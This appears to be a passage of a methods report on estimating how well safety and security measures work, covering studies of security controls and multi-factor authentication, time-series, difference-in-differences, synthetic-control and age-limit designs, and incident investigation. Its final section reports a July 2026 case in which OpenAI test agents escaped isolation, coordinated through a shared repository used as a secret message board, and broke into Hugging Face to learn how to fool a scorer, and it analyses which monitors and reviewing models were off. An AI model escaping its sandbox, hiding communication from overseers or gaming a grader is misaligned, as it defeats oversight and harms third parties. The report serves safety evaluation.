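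Gandal and colleagues defend the instrument on several grounds. The firms that implemented the guidance resembled the others in most measured characteristics, such as the share in high technology (24% and 25%). Attackers generally could not see which firms had implemented it. The guidance appeared at least 18 months before the period the survey asked about, so firms had time to act on it first. They also argue that vigilance can reduce incidents only by leading firms to take precautions. They accept that some firms may have implemented the guidance because of an attack, but calculate that this would make the precautions look less effective than they are.

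The defence deals better with timing than with maturity. Among firms that took all six precautions, 47% of those that had implemented the guidance had handled an attack, compared with 65% of those that had not. Gandal and colleagues see this as evidence that many firms in the second group took the precautions only after an attack. But the same gap would appear if vigilant firms got more protection from the same precautions. Survey data that record only whether a precaution exists cannot separate the two explanations.

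The survey's outcome, whether a firm handled an attack, is also ambiguous. A firm can handle an attack only if it notices one, and the survey counts failed attempts as well as successful breaches. Vigilant firms should notice more attacks. That would make precautions look less effective, so it strengthens the case that they help. But a filter that blocks malicious emails without staff noticing may leave them with nothing to handle. Only about a tenth of the firms that handled an attack reported harm, and the study does not estimate the effect of precautions on harm.

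The size of the effect is uncertain even if the instrument is valid. The 95% interval for the six precautions runs from an 81-percentage-point reduction in risk to a 5-point increase. The model subtracts 38 points from every firm's risk, so for a small firm with none of the listed risk factors, it predicts a fall from 26% to minus 12%. The study provides good evidence that the positive association in the raw data is misleading, but weak evidence that the six precautions halve the risk.

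### Multi-factor authentication for accounts and for companies

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) estimated in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* that it reduces the risk of an attacker taking over a business account by 99.22%. They work for Microsoft, which sells the login system they studied. Over five months in 2022, Microsoft's specialists confirmed 1,525 takeovers of accounts with the extra check and 15,195 of accounts without it. From random samples of accounts, the researchers estimated that the specialists had confirmed about 2.6% of all takeovers in the first group and 0.2% in the second, which gave totals of about 59,000 and 7.1 million. Dividing each total by the number of accounts in its group gave risks of 0.0079% and 1.0071%.

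The correction for missed takeovers changes the estimate a great deal, because the confirmed cases alone would imply a reduction of about 91%. The comparison also doesn't adjust for who uses the extra check, and careful organisations probably use it more. But Meyer and colleagues also found 7,861 protected accounts whose passwords attackers had obtained and tried to use, and the extra check stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Most of these attackers had the correct password and would presumably have got in without the check, so this result hardly depends on how the organisations differ.

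Evidence about whole companies looks very different. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* compares questionnaires from the insurance broker's clients with a year of reported cyber events, such as insurance claims. For each control, it divides the probability of an event without the control by the probability with it. The ratio was 1.44 for multi-factor authentication covering remote logins, administrators and critical systems, so companies that used it were about 31% less likely to have an event. Woods and Seymour point out that this was the weakest association among the 11 controls they compared. The ratios for the separate questions about administrators and critical systems were 0.85 and 0.84, so companies that answered yes were more likely to have an event.

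Both results can be correct. If half of a company's incidents begin with a stolen password, and 60% of the accounts attackers try have the extra check, then blocking 99% of attempts on those accounts prevents about 30% of incidents (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.99). That is almost exactly the reduction in Marsh McLennan's data, although the 50% and 60% are only illustrative. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies may apply the check inconsistently, and that Marsh's clients may face more capable attackers. They cite a Google study in which a check on the user's device stopped 94% of phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones.

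Confounding could also explain part of the gap. Marsh McLennan tested each control without adjusting for company size, threat level or other controls. Companies that protect their critical systems with an extra login check may do so because they have more worth stealing. Security maturity would bias the result the other way. Woods and Seymour see signs of this maturity, because companies with the check also pay ransoms less often.

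Maturity may have an even larger effect on the result for the control that scored highest. Companies that used software to enforce secure settings on their systems, a form of "hardening", were 5.58 times less likely to have an event than those that did not. But 96% of companies did this, so the comparison depends on the other 4%, which may well have been careless in many ways. Woods and Seymour found support for hardening in several other studies, so it probably helps, but 5.58 is a poor estimate of how much.

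Similarly, if reviewers at an approval gate refuse 95% of the dangerous deletions they see, the company's total number of incidents may still fall by much less than 95%, because some agents have no gate and some incidents involve no deletion. An analyst should therefore state whether an estimate applies to an action, an agent or a whole company.

### Measuring maturity at AI companies

Existing research on companies' security offers a starting point. Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest (2019), in *Risky Business*, found that measurements taken from outside a company's network explained nearly half of the variation in botnet infections, in which criminals take control of its computers. They suggest adding internal practices such as password rules, training and access controls. For AI, the internal practices probably matter more, since an outside scan cannot show what an agent is allowed to delete.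 Useful indicators might include:

| | Companies that use agents | Companies that develop models |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Share of agents with only the permissions they need | Share of staff who can copy a model's weights |
| Isolation | Share of test agents that cannot reach live data | Share of test environments with no internet access |
| Repair | Days to install a critical software update | Days to fix a reported way around a safeguard |
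| Recovery | Share of backups that restore correctly in a test | Minutes to shut down a misbehaving agent in a drill |

These indicators measure how well a company implements a practice, because whether it uses the practice at all becomes less informative as more companies adopt it. According to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk*, 90% to 100% of companies in a later Marsh McLennan analysis used multi-factor authentication, and the type they used had become more informative than whether they used it.

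Regular drills may be a particularly good indicator of an organisation's security maturity. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) links regular breach-response drills to fewer breach-related insurance claims. Drills cannot stop an attacker from getting in, so part of the association is probably because companies that hold them have better security overall, although a quick response might also keep a breach from becoming a claim.

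The table leaves out monitoring, which belongs under detection capacity. Recorded incidents are also a bad test of a maturity score, because mature companies tend to record a larger share of the incidents they have.

Maturity scores still need an independent test. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends pairing any maturity score with a separate outcome, because a score that predicts nothing observable only describes a company's paperwork. Outside testers could attempt the same attacks on each company that uses agents and check whether companies with higher scores resist more. As with any adjustment, the scores should date from before the gate was introduced.

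Even a good maturity score would be of little help in comparing the developers of the most advanced models, because there are so few of them. With five developers, a regression of incident rates on the gate, maturity, exposure and threat has five unknowns, including the baseline rate. It can usually fit any five incident rates perfectly, so it cannot show whether the gate works. Comparing similar products or teams within each developer is more promising.

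## Using the date on which a safeguard was introduced

When developers differ too much to compare with one another, an analyst can compare each developer's incident data from before and after it introduced a safeguard. As in a self-controlled case series, this controls for whatever stays the same, including the developer's general standard of security. The analyst still has to consider what else changed around that date and why the developer chose that date.

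### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series extends the trend from before the safeguard into the period after it, and compares the extension with what actually happened. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain the method step by step. For an approval gate, the equation is:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X

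Y is the expected number of incidents in month T. The gate starts in month T₀, and X is 0 before then and 1 afterwards. The expected number is the sum of a starting level, a steady monthly trend, a jump when the gate starts, and any change in the trend from then on.

This is the corrected version from Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini's *Corrigendum* (2020). The original equation had TX instead of (T − T₀)X, which changes the meaning of β₂. For example, if a gate starts in month 24 and immediately prevents six incidents a month, then half an incident more with each month that passes, β₂ is −6 in the corrected equation. In the original it is +6, because −6 − 0.5(T − 24) equals 6 − 0.5T. An analyst who read that as the immediate effect would conclude that the gate caused six extra incidents a month.

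The tutorial's example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began in January 2005. From 59 months of hospital admissions for heart attacks and similar events, Lopez Bernal and colleagues estimate that the ban reduced admissions by 11%, or 12% after adjusting for season. Their model includes only an immediate change in level, because earlier evidence suggested that smoke's short-term effects on the heart fade quickly. They advise choosing the shape of the effect before looking at the results, because an analyst who tries several will often find one that fits random fluctuations. An approval gate might have an immediate effect that weakens as reviewers tire, so its model would need both a change in level and a change in trend.

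The analyst should also check whether the statistical model's errors in neighbouring months resemble each other. If they do, the usual formulas overstate the precision. The Italian series had at least 600 admissions every month, but a company with three agent incidents a month cannot estimate a trend, a jump and a change in trend with any confidence.

Gradual changes in recording do less damage than sudden ones. Italian hospitals had been introducing a new blood test for heart damage since 2000, and its steady spread would mostly become part of the trend. If every hospital had adopted the test in January 2005, the model could not have separated its effect from the ban's. Companies that install an approval gate may well improve their logging on the same day, as the adopters do in the invented example:

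| | Year before the gate | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters' true incidents | 160 | 80 |
| Adopters' recording probability | 25% | 40% |
| Adopters' recorded incidents | 40 | 32 |
| Non-adopters' recorded incidents | 10 | 10 |

The gate halved the adopters' true number of incidents, but their recorded incidents fell by only 20% because better logging raised the share they record from 25% to 40%. Dividing the recorded ratio of 0.8 by 1.6 (40% / 25%) gives the correct ratio of 0.5.

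The company can no longer plant test events in the year before the gate, but it may be able to run its old logging rules on the later year's data. If the old rules would have caught 20 of the 32 incidents, the comparison is between 20 and 40, and the ratio is again 0.5. The company should also leave out incidents that only the gate's reviewers noticed.

### Difference-in-differences

The adopters' incidents might have fallen without the gate, for instance because a new model made everybody's agents more reliable. Difference-in-differences uses the change among non-adopters to estimate what would have happened to adopters. If A stands for the adopters' average, N for the non-adopters', and 0 and 1 for before and after:

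effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (N₁ − N₀)

In words, the effect is the adopters' change minus the non-adopters' change. For incident counts, it is usually better to divide than to subtract:

ratio = (A₁ / A₀) / (N₁ / N₀) = (32/40) / (10/10) = 0.8

Comparing the two groups only after the gate gave a ratio of 3.2, because adopters ran more tasks, recorded more of their incidents and had better security. Those differences cancel here to the extent that they existed before the gate. The logging improvement does not cancel, because only adopters had it, so the analyst still has to divide by 1.6.

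A comparison group also adds noise. If we treat the 1.6 as exact, the 95% interval for the adopters' own change runs from 0.31 to 0.80. Including the non-adopters, who had only ten incidents in each year, widens the interval to between 0.19 and 1.35. The comparison helps the analyst avoid mistaking a general improvement in agents for an effect of the gate, but there are too few incidents for it to show whether the gate works.

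*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) sets out the two assumptions behind the method. The first, parallel trends, is that without the safeguard the average outcomes of both groups would have changed by the same amount. The second, no anticipation, is that the safeguard has no effect before it starts. An approval gate could violate this if engineers who know it is coming rush risky deletions through in the week before it starts. This would add incidents to the period before the gate and remove them from the period after, making the gate look more effective than it is. Leaving out the weeks between the announcement and the start reduces this problem.

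Parallel trends can hold for ratios but not for differences. If everyone runs 50% more tasks in the second year and logging doesn't change, the non-adopters' recorded incidents rise from 10 to 15. The adopters' go from 40 to 30 if they introduce a gate that halves incidents. Adding the non-adopters' increase of 5 to the adopters' 40 gives an estimate of 45 incidents without the gate, so the ratio of incidents with the gate to incidents without it appears to be 0.67. Multiplying 40 by the non-adopters' growth factor of 1.5 gives 60, and therefore the correct ratio of 0.5. Using ratios works better here because the number of recorded incidents is the product of exposure, the incident rate and the share of incidents recorded.

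*When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) proves that parallel trends holds for every form of the outcome, such as its level or its logarithm, only in three cases: the safeguard was as good as randomly assigned, the distribution of outcomes without it would have been stable over time in each group, or the population is a mixture of the first two cases. The paper shows how to test for this using data on American minimum wages, and finds that if parallel trends had held for every form of the outcome between 2007 and 2015, some wage bands would have contained a negative number of workers.

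Analysts usually check whether the two groups moved in parallel before the safeguard. Roth and colleagues warn that there is often too little data for this check to detect a serious difference, and that reporting results only when it finds no problem can add bias. They also describe methods that allow for some departure from parallel trends. For example, if the ratio of adopters' to non-adopters' incidents had never drifted by more than 10% between years, the analyst could assume a drift of up to 10% after the gate too, and replace the estimate of 0.5 with a range from 0.45 to 0.55, which covers only this source of error.

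If the gap between the groups was already changing steadily, the analyst can project that change forward, as *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) proposes. This method assumes that, without the safeguard, the gap would have kept changing in the same way instead of staying constant. That assumption is risky for agents, because their abilities and uses change abruptly with each new model.

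### When companies adopt at different times

Companies rarely all adopt a safeguard on the same day, which helps because a one-off event such as a model release is less likely to coincide with every adoption. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) notes that researchers can also partly test some versions of the parallel-trends assumption when adoption dates differ, but not when they are the same.

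However, the standard regression for such data can go wrong if the safeguard's effect changes over time. The regression gives each company its own baseline and each month its own level, then estimates a single effect. In doing so, it sometimes uses companies that already have the safeguard as the comparison group for companies that are just starting, which Roth and colleagues call a "forbidden" comparison. Consider two companies that would each have 40 incidents a quarter without a gate:

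| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Company that adopted in winter | 30 | 15 |
| Company that adopts in summer | 40 | 30 |

The gate reduces incidents at both companies, and it becomes more effective as reviewers gain experience. Quarterly incidents fall by 10 at the company that adopts it in summer and by a further 15 at the earlier adopter. If the analyst uses the earlier adopter as the comparison, the gate appears to add five incidents a quarter.

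Newer methods avoid this error. One compares each new adopter only with companies that do not yet have the safeguard, then averages the results. Another fits the regression only to data from periods when companies did not have the safeguard, then uses it to predict how many incidents adopters would have had without the safeguard.

Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to replicate 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers in which units adopted a treatment at different times. Switching from the standard regression to a newer method reversed the sign of the estimate in 12.0% to 14.9% of comparisons. Many of those reversals were probably noise, since only 2.8% to 3.9% of comparisons had both a reversal and a statistically significant difference between the estimates. The newer methods' standard errors were also 9% to 40% larger on average.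 The standard regression is therefore less risky than the theory suggests, but the effect of a gate could easily change as reviewers learn or tire, so an analyst should at least check the result with a newer method.

Researchers already use these methods on AI data. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) studied open-source software projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, at different times. The paper matched these projects with similar ones and predicted what would have happened without the tool. The same design would work for a safeguard if projects recorded when they switched it on and what incidents they had.

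Age limits on social media could also be studied this way. According to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), Greece introduced a ban for under-15s starting in October 2025, and France, Portugal, Austria and Denmark planned bans for 2026. Researchers could compare countries that act earlier with those that act later, but they would need to measure harm the same way in every country. They could, for example, use a survey that includes teenagers who get around the ban, because platforms' own records would miss those who claim to be adults.

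### Synthetic control

If only one company adopts a safeguard, there may be no other company whose incidents followed a similar trend beforehand. The synthetic control method instead combines several companies into one comparison. *Natural Experiments*, an overview of methods in public health, describes this comparison as the weighted average of candidates that best matches the affected area before the policy, on both the outcome and its predictors. Researchers have used the method to evaluate a tobacco-control programme that California introduced in 1988, with other American states as the candidates.

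For adopter 1 and candidates j, the analyst chooses weights w that are not negative and add up to 1, so that before the safeguard:

Y₁ ≈ Σ wⱼYⱼ

The effect is then the gap that opens up afterwards, as *Evaluating the Health Impact of Large-Scale Public Policy Changes* sets out:

effect = Y₁(after) − Σ wⱼYⱼ(after)

The figures below are incidents per million tasks, and company A introduces a gate before the fourth quarter:

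| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 20 | 24 | 28 | 16 |
| Company B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Company C | 30 | 36 | 42 | 48 |
| Half B, half C | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |

The average of B and C matches A exactly for three quarters, although neither resembles A alone. The average then rises to 32 while A falls to 16, so the estimated ratio is 0.5. *Examination of the Synthetic Control Method for Evaluating Health Policies* (Kreif, Grieve and colleagues, 2015) points out that synthetic control allows the effect of unmeasured confounders to change over time, whereas difference-in-differences assumes it is constant. Synthetic control still requires that the weighted companies would respond to those changes as the adopter does. Three quarters of matching data are weak evidence of that, because with enough candidates some combination will match a short series by luck.

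The usual check is to repeat the calculation for each candidate as though it had adopted the safeguard. If A's gap is no larger than the candidates' gaps, there is little reason to think the gate caused it. This check needs many candidates. With one adopter and four candidates, the adopter would have the largest gap one time in five even if the gate did nothing. Synthetic control is therefore poorly suited to comparing the few developers of the most advanced models, but it could work for the many companies that use their agents.

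### Adoption after a bad year

Companies often introduce a safeguard after a year with unusually many incidents. Part of that year's high count will have been bad luck, so the next year's count will probably be lower even if the safeguard does nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Traffic engineers regularly face the same problem, because they tend to rebuild junctions that have just had many crashes.

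Ezra Hauer, a road-safety researcher, developed a correction that uses an empirical Bayes estimate. It combines a site's own record with the average for similar sites:

expected incidents = w × average of similar firms + (1 − w) × the firm's own count

w = average / (average + variance of the firms' true rates)

If similar firms have nearly the same true rate, w is close to 1, and an unusual count is probably due to chance. If their true rates differ greatly, w is close to 0, and the firm's own record is more informative. Assuming each firm's incidents follow a Poisson distribution, the analyst can estimate the variance of the true rates by subtracting the average count from the variance of the counts.

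For example, a firm has nine incidents in the year before it adopts a gate, while similar firms average three. If the variance of the similar firms' counts is 6, the variance of their true rates is 6 − 3 = 3. The weight is then 3 / (3 + 3) = 0.5, and the firm's expected number is:

0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 9 = 6

If the firm has five incidents in the following year, against an expected six, the gate appears to have reduced incidents by 17%. A plain comparison with the previous year's nine incidents would give a reduction of 44%. If similar firms' incidents also rose by 10% in the second year, the expected number would be 6.6 and the estimated reduction 24%.

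*Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (Corona-Fraga, Díaz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 organisations that introduced packages of measures such as registering unknown devices, removing privileged accounts and extending their logs. Together they had 406 incidents in the six months before the changes and 249 in the six months after, a fall of 39%. There was no comparison group. In the seven organisations that had started with at least 30 incidents, the total fell by 46%, compared with 27% in the others. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, but so would stronger existing controls at the organisations with fewer incidents, which is how Corona-Fraga and colleagues explain the small falls at financial firms.

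Hauer's correction indicates how large regression to the mean could be. The 15 organisations averaged 27 incidents beforehand, with a variance of about 86, so the weight on the group average, w, is 27/86, or 0.31. One public body had 49 incidents before and 24 after, a fall of 51%. Its expected number is 0.31 × 27 + 0.69 × 49 ≈ 42, which reduces the fall to 43%. But the correction cannot show whether the whole group joined the study after a bad half-year, because the average of 27 comes from the same organisations. Checking this would require records from similar organisations outside the study.

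Increased logging biases the study in the other direction. The public body's logging coverage rose from under 10% to over 94%, so it probably noticed more of its incidents afterwards. The results also call for caution because all four financial firms recorded exactly one incident fewer than before, which is much less variation than chance would normally produce. Corona-Fraga and colleagues recommend that future studies use matched comparison organisations or introduce the measures at different times.

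### Tests on self-driving cars and deepfakes

Abraham and colleagues applied before-and-after tests to the AI Incident Database. For self-driving cars, they chose 17 events, such as fatal crashes, new federal policies and company suspensions, and compared the six months before each with the six months after. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for testing so many events. They had expected eight of the events to reduce incidents. Incidents fell after three of these, rose after four, and showed no clear change after one.

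Abraham and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the industry responds quickly, so that each six-month window mixes the shock with the response. A simpler explanation is that the tests had almost no chance of finding anything. The database averaged 0.62 self-driving incidents a month, with a variance of 0.75. If a safeguard had then eliminated every incident, the test statistic would typically have been:

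0.62 / √(0.75/6) = 1.75

A test comparing two six-month periods needs a t-statistic of about 2.23 to be significant at the 5% level, even before correcting for multiple tests. The null results are therefore not evidence that the policies failed. The tests also could not separate the effects of events that happened in the same month. Uber's fatal crash and its decision to suspend testing were both in March 2018, so the tests compared the same periods for both events and gave the same result.

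Abraham and colleagues tested 22 laws, policies and other initiatives on deepfakes, using three-month windows. They measured a risk score adjusted for media attention and the availability of deepfake tools. After TikTok updated its policy in August 2020, the score fell by 1.78 standard deviations (p = 0.002 after correction). They conclude that early action by platforms worked, while later international agreements and laws did not.

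The incidents give little support for this conclusion. The database averaged 0.2 deepfake incidents a month from March 2017 to June 2020, and 0.3 a month from July 2020 to September 2021. At those rates, a three-month window contains about one incident or none. The counts also cover every platform, so a fall might have nothing to do with TikTok.

The score can fall even when incidents do not, because of how Abraham and colleagues calculate it:

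score = log(incidents) − log(incidents predicted by the model)

The predicted number of incidents rises with a measure of exposure based on how many GitHub users have starred eight popular deepfake and voice-cloning tools. The score therefore drops as these tools gain stars, unless the number of recorded incidents keeps pace. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, any month without an incident needs a substitute value, and the score for that month then depends only on the substitute and the prediction.

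Another part of the same paper offers a different explanation for the low scores. An algorithm that detects changes in level found a low period from July 2020 to September 2021, which Abraham and colleagues label "COVID-era suppression". This period began a month before TikTok's policy. If the pandemic reduced either deepfakes or the reporting of them, the reduction would look like an effect of TikTok's policy in a before-and-after test.

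The score rose by 1.77 standard deviations (p = 0.006) after Facebook launched a contest to build deepfake detectors in December 2019. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the contest may have helped people discover new methods of attack. But the score rose even though Facebook also banned deepfakes in January 2020, within the same three-month window. The TikTok and Facebook swings were opposite and almost equal in size, which is easier to explain as instability in a score based on very few incidents than as one platform's policy working and the other's backfiring. The TikTok result is therefore very weak evidence that TikTok's policy reduced deepfakes.

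Grouping the policies into waves does not solve the problem. The score rose by about one standard deviation around the first two waves, in early 2020 and early 2022, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to an existing upward trend. An interrupted time series would have modeled that trend, but with so few incidents the estimate would still have been very uncertain.

### Changes that arrive on the same date

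Developers often release a safeguard together with a new model. If a developer adds a filter and a more reliable model on the same day and incidents halve, the records show only the combined effect. An analyst can separate the two if some customers get the model without the filter. If incidents fall to 80% of their previous level for those customers and to 50% for everyone else, the filter's ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.63. This assumes that the new model helps both groups equally, which would be wrong if the customers without the filter were security researchers who deliberately provoke failures.

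Late reports can also make a new safeguard look effective. Suppose ten incidents happen every month, and 40% are reported within the month, 70% by the end of the next and 90% by the end of the one after. Three months after the introduction of a safeguard that has no effect, an analyst will count 9 + 7 + 4 = 20 of the 30 incidents, so the safeguard will appear to have prevented a third. The analyst could divide each month's count by the share of reports that should have arrived, which would restore the 30. Abraham and colleagues made a similar adjustment to their deepfake counts, multiplying the latest month by up to five, but this also multiplies the effect of chance on that month's count. It may be better to wait, or to count only incidents reported within 30 days of happening, both before and after the safeguard was introduced. Both the 30-day rule and the adjustment fail if the safeguard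 changes how quickly people report.

A new reporting law can hide a safeguard's effect. If a company introduces a safeguard in the month that a law first requires it to report incidents, and the law doubles the share it reports, a safeguard that halves true incidents will appear to do nothing. Comparing the company with others that did not adopt the safeguard helps only if the law has the same effect on their reporting, which is unlikely if they reported much less before it. An analyst can avoid the problem by using internal logs in which recording did not change, or by counting only incidents that companies already had to report before the law.

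### Comparing people on either side of an age limit

Some safeguards apply only below a certain age, which gives the analyst a comparison within the same month, with the same model and under the same law. Bouttell, Craig and colleagues (2018), in *Synthetic control methodology as a tool for evaluating population-level health interventions*, list this design, regression discontinuity, among the ways to evaluate policies without a trial. Suppose a chatbot has extra protections for users under 18. Users who are about to turn 18 should be very similar to users who have just done so, apart from the protections. The equation is:

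Y = a + b(age − 18) + cP + d(age − 18)P

Y is the rate of harmful responses, and P is 1 for users under 18 and 0 for everyone else. The rate may change gradually with age, at a different pace above and below 18, and c is the sudden difference at 18. The gradual terms matter because 14-year-olds and 22-year-olds use chatbots differently, whether or not they have protections.

If the chatbot has to guess users' ages, some people will be on the wrong side. Suppose 80% of users just under 18 have the protections, along with 10% of those just over. The rates of harmful responses are 6 per 10,000 conversations just under the limit and 9.5 just over it. The gap of 3.5 comes from a 70-point difference in protection, so the effect of the protections themselves is:

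3.5 / 0.7 = 5 fewer harmful responses per 10,000 conversations

This is valid only if nothing else changes at 18. A sudden jump in the number of accounts just above the limit would suggest that teenagers are lying about their age to avoid the protections, and those who do may be more likely to seek out harmful material. The analyst should also look for jumps at ages where no rule changes, such as 17 or 19, since a jump there would suggest that the model fits the data badly. Recording can also change at 18. If parents receive alerts about younger users' conversations, they will report incidents that nobody would report for an adult. To avoid this, graders who do not know the users' ages could score a random sample of conversations from both sides of the limit.

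Even a well-run study of this kind measures the effect only for people close to 18. It can't show whether the protections work for 13-year-olds, who may trust a chatbot more and be less able to get around its restrictions.

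## Using investigations of single incidents and near misses

An investigation of a single incident reconstructs the path from a hazard, such as an agent with permission to delete customer records, to the harm, and establishes what each safeguard along the way did. It can show details that a count of deleted databases cannot, such as whether an approval gate was switched on at the time of a deletion and what the reviewer saw before clicking "approve".

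In barrier analysis, safety engineers list everything that stood, or should have stood, between the hazard and the harm. They ask whether each barrier was present, was active at the time, and could have acted on this particular event. Suppose the retailer's agent deletes the table of customer orders even though the company has an approval gate. Investigators find that nobody had limited the agent's permissions, so that barrier was absent. The gate was present and active, but its screen described the deletion as "routine clean-up", so the reviewer had little chance of catching it. The nightly backups had stopped working a week earlier. If the company knew only that the gate had failed, it might scrap the gate. The investigation gives it reason to rewrite the approval screen and repair the backups instead.

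For a safeguard that was missing, investigators ask a counterfactual question: would it have stopped this incident? If the safeguard would have stopped incident i with probability qᵢ, the estimated rate ratio from n incidents is:

rate ratio = 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) / n

In the approval-gate example, the non-adopters recorded ten incidents. If investigators conclude that a gate would have stopped five of them, the estimated share of incidents a gate prevents is 50%. This method needs no comparison group, so differences in exposure and security maturity between companies do not distort the estimate. But it assumes that the recorded incidents resemble the unrecorded ones, that a gate causes no new incidents, and that the investigators are right. Even if the investigators are right, with only ten incidents the true share could be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

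### Scoring measures against past accidents

American aviation has used this approach on a large scale. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997, after 13 major fatal accidents in 30 months had killed 841 people. They aimed to cut the risk of fatal accidents by 80% in ten years. AeroSafety World (2007) describes how CAST's analysts studied crashes in which pilots flew a working plane into the ground. They took ten detailed accident reports, wrote out the sequence of events in each, identified the problems, and proposed measures against each problem. This produced 106 proposals, each with an estimated effectiveness.

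The scoring is easiest to follow in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Accident Reduction (ALAR) Joint Safety Implementation Team (JSIT)* (2001). Analysts proposed 192 measures and rated 171 of them, on a scale up to 6, for how well they would prevent accidents like those under study. Eight scored zero. A second group rated each measure's feasibility from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two ratings. A project became a high priority if it contained any measure with a product of at least 5.1, and 13 of the 20 projects qualified.

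This product helps to decide what to do first, but it does not estimate an effect. A measure rated 2 for effectiveness and 3 for feasibility scores 6, the same as one rated 4 and 1.5, although the second measure is twice as effective on CAST's scale. To estimate the effect, a separate CAST group weighted each accident by its severity (s) and judged what share of its risk (e) a project would remove:

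share of risk removed = Σ sᵢeᵢ / Σ sᵢ

Suppose three agent incidents cost $1 million, $200,000 and $100,000, and experts estimate that an approval gate would have had a 50%, 90% and 90% chance of stopping them. On those estimates, the gate would have prevented an expected 59% of the losses. If the experts lowered their estimate for the largest incident from 50% to 20%, the expected reduction would drop to 36%, so the result can depend mostly on how experts judge a single incident.

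### How much of the fall in risk CAST can claim

CAST used expert scores to estimate that its projects had removed 73% of the risk of fatal accidents by 2007. AeroSafety World reports this estimate as a fall in risk. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) gives a larger, observed fall of 83% in American fatality risk between 1998 and 2008, and credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

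Flying was also becoming safer anyway. ScienceBlog's *Airline Safety Continues to Improve, New MIT Study Shows* gives the worldwide risk as one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 and one per 7.9 million in 2008–17. Energy Daily, reporting the same study, puts the usual decline at about 7% a year. Ten years at that pace would reduce risk by 52%:

0.93¹⁰ = 0.48

An 83% fall leaves 0.17 of the original risk. The worldwide trend alone would have left 0.48, so American risk ended about 65% lower than that trend would predict (0.17/0.48 = 0.35). New aircraft and regulations also contributed to this difference, and some of it was probably regression to the mean, because CAST began after an unusually bad run of accidents. On the other hand, the worldwide trend includes countries such as China that adopted CAST's measures, which tends to make the comparison understate CAST's effect.

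Chance also affects yearly totals, because fatal accidents are rare. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents over 23 years, with a combined fatality risk of 13.9 "full planeload equivalents". On this measure, an accident that kills half the people on board counts as half a planeload. The average is about 0.6 a year, so a single crash that kills everyone on board can more than double a year's total.

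Early evaluation was weak. *Aviation Safety*, a 2000 review by Congress's auditors, GAO, found that in the FAA's wider Safer Skies programme, only one of the five teams already introducing measures had a way to check whether its measures worked. GAO later reported that the FAA was tracking measures by compliance with the plan, predicted effectiveness and risk management. A measure could score well on the first two even if it had no effect. CAST probably saved lives, but its scores are more useful for choosing measures than for estimating their effect. A stronger test would compare the types of accident the measures targeted with the types they did not.

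### The breach of Hugging Face

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this kind of investigation to AI. Investigators look for causes in the system (such as its training and standing instructions), in the context (the task, tools and information) and in the agent's own errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. To test these explanations, they need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. Public databases seldom provide any of this.

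An incident in July 2026 produced an unusually full public record. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, agents escaped an environment meant to cut them off from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared software repository as a secret message board, about 700 of whom joined the attack.

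All three kinds of cause appear in the findings. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings when the intended tools failed, and that such probing became more common during training. The context included tasks that may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Because OpenAI knew the full list of tasks, it is possible to calculate that agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as any other:

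(93% / 22%) / (7% / 78%) ≈ 47

The agents also wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. Joining the attack was a bad decision rather than a misunderstanding, since agents recognised that it was outside their task.

A barrier analysis of the published findings gives this picture:

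| Safeguard | During the tests | What the findings show |
|---|---|---|
| Filters against dangerous cyber activity | Off, so that OpenAI could measure the models' full ability | METR thinks they would probably have blocked many actions, but did not assess whether they would have prevented the attack |
| Isolation from the internet | Active | Agents got around it through an unknown flaw in a shared service |
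| Security alerts | Active | Staff investigated an alert on 27 June but let the tests continue |
| Monitoring of agents' written reasoning | Mainly covered internal coding, not research tests | OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |
| A second model that reviews risky actions | Not in use | In OpenAI's preliminary tests, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run |

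The breach is therefore evidence that the isolation was inadequate. Neither the filters nor the reviewing model was running, so the breach is not evidence that they work badly.

### Whether the missing safeguards would have stopped it

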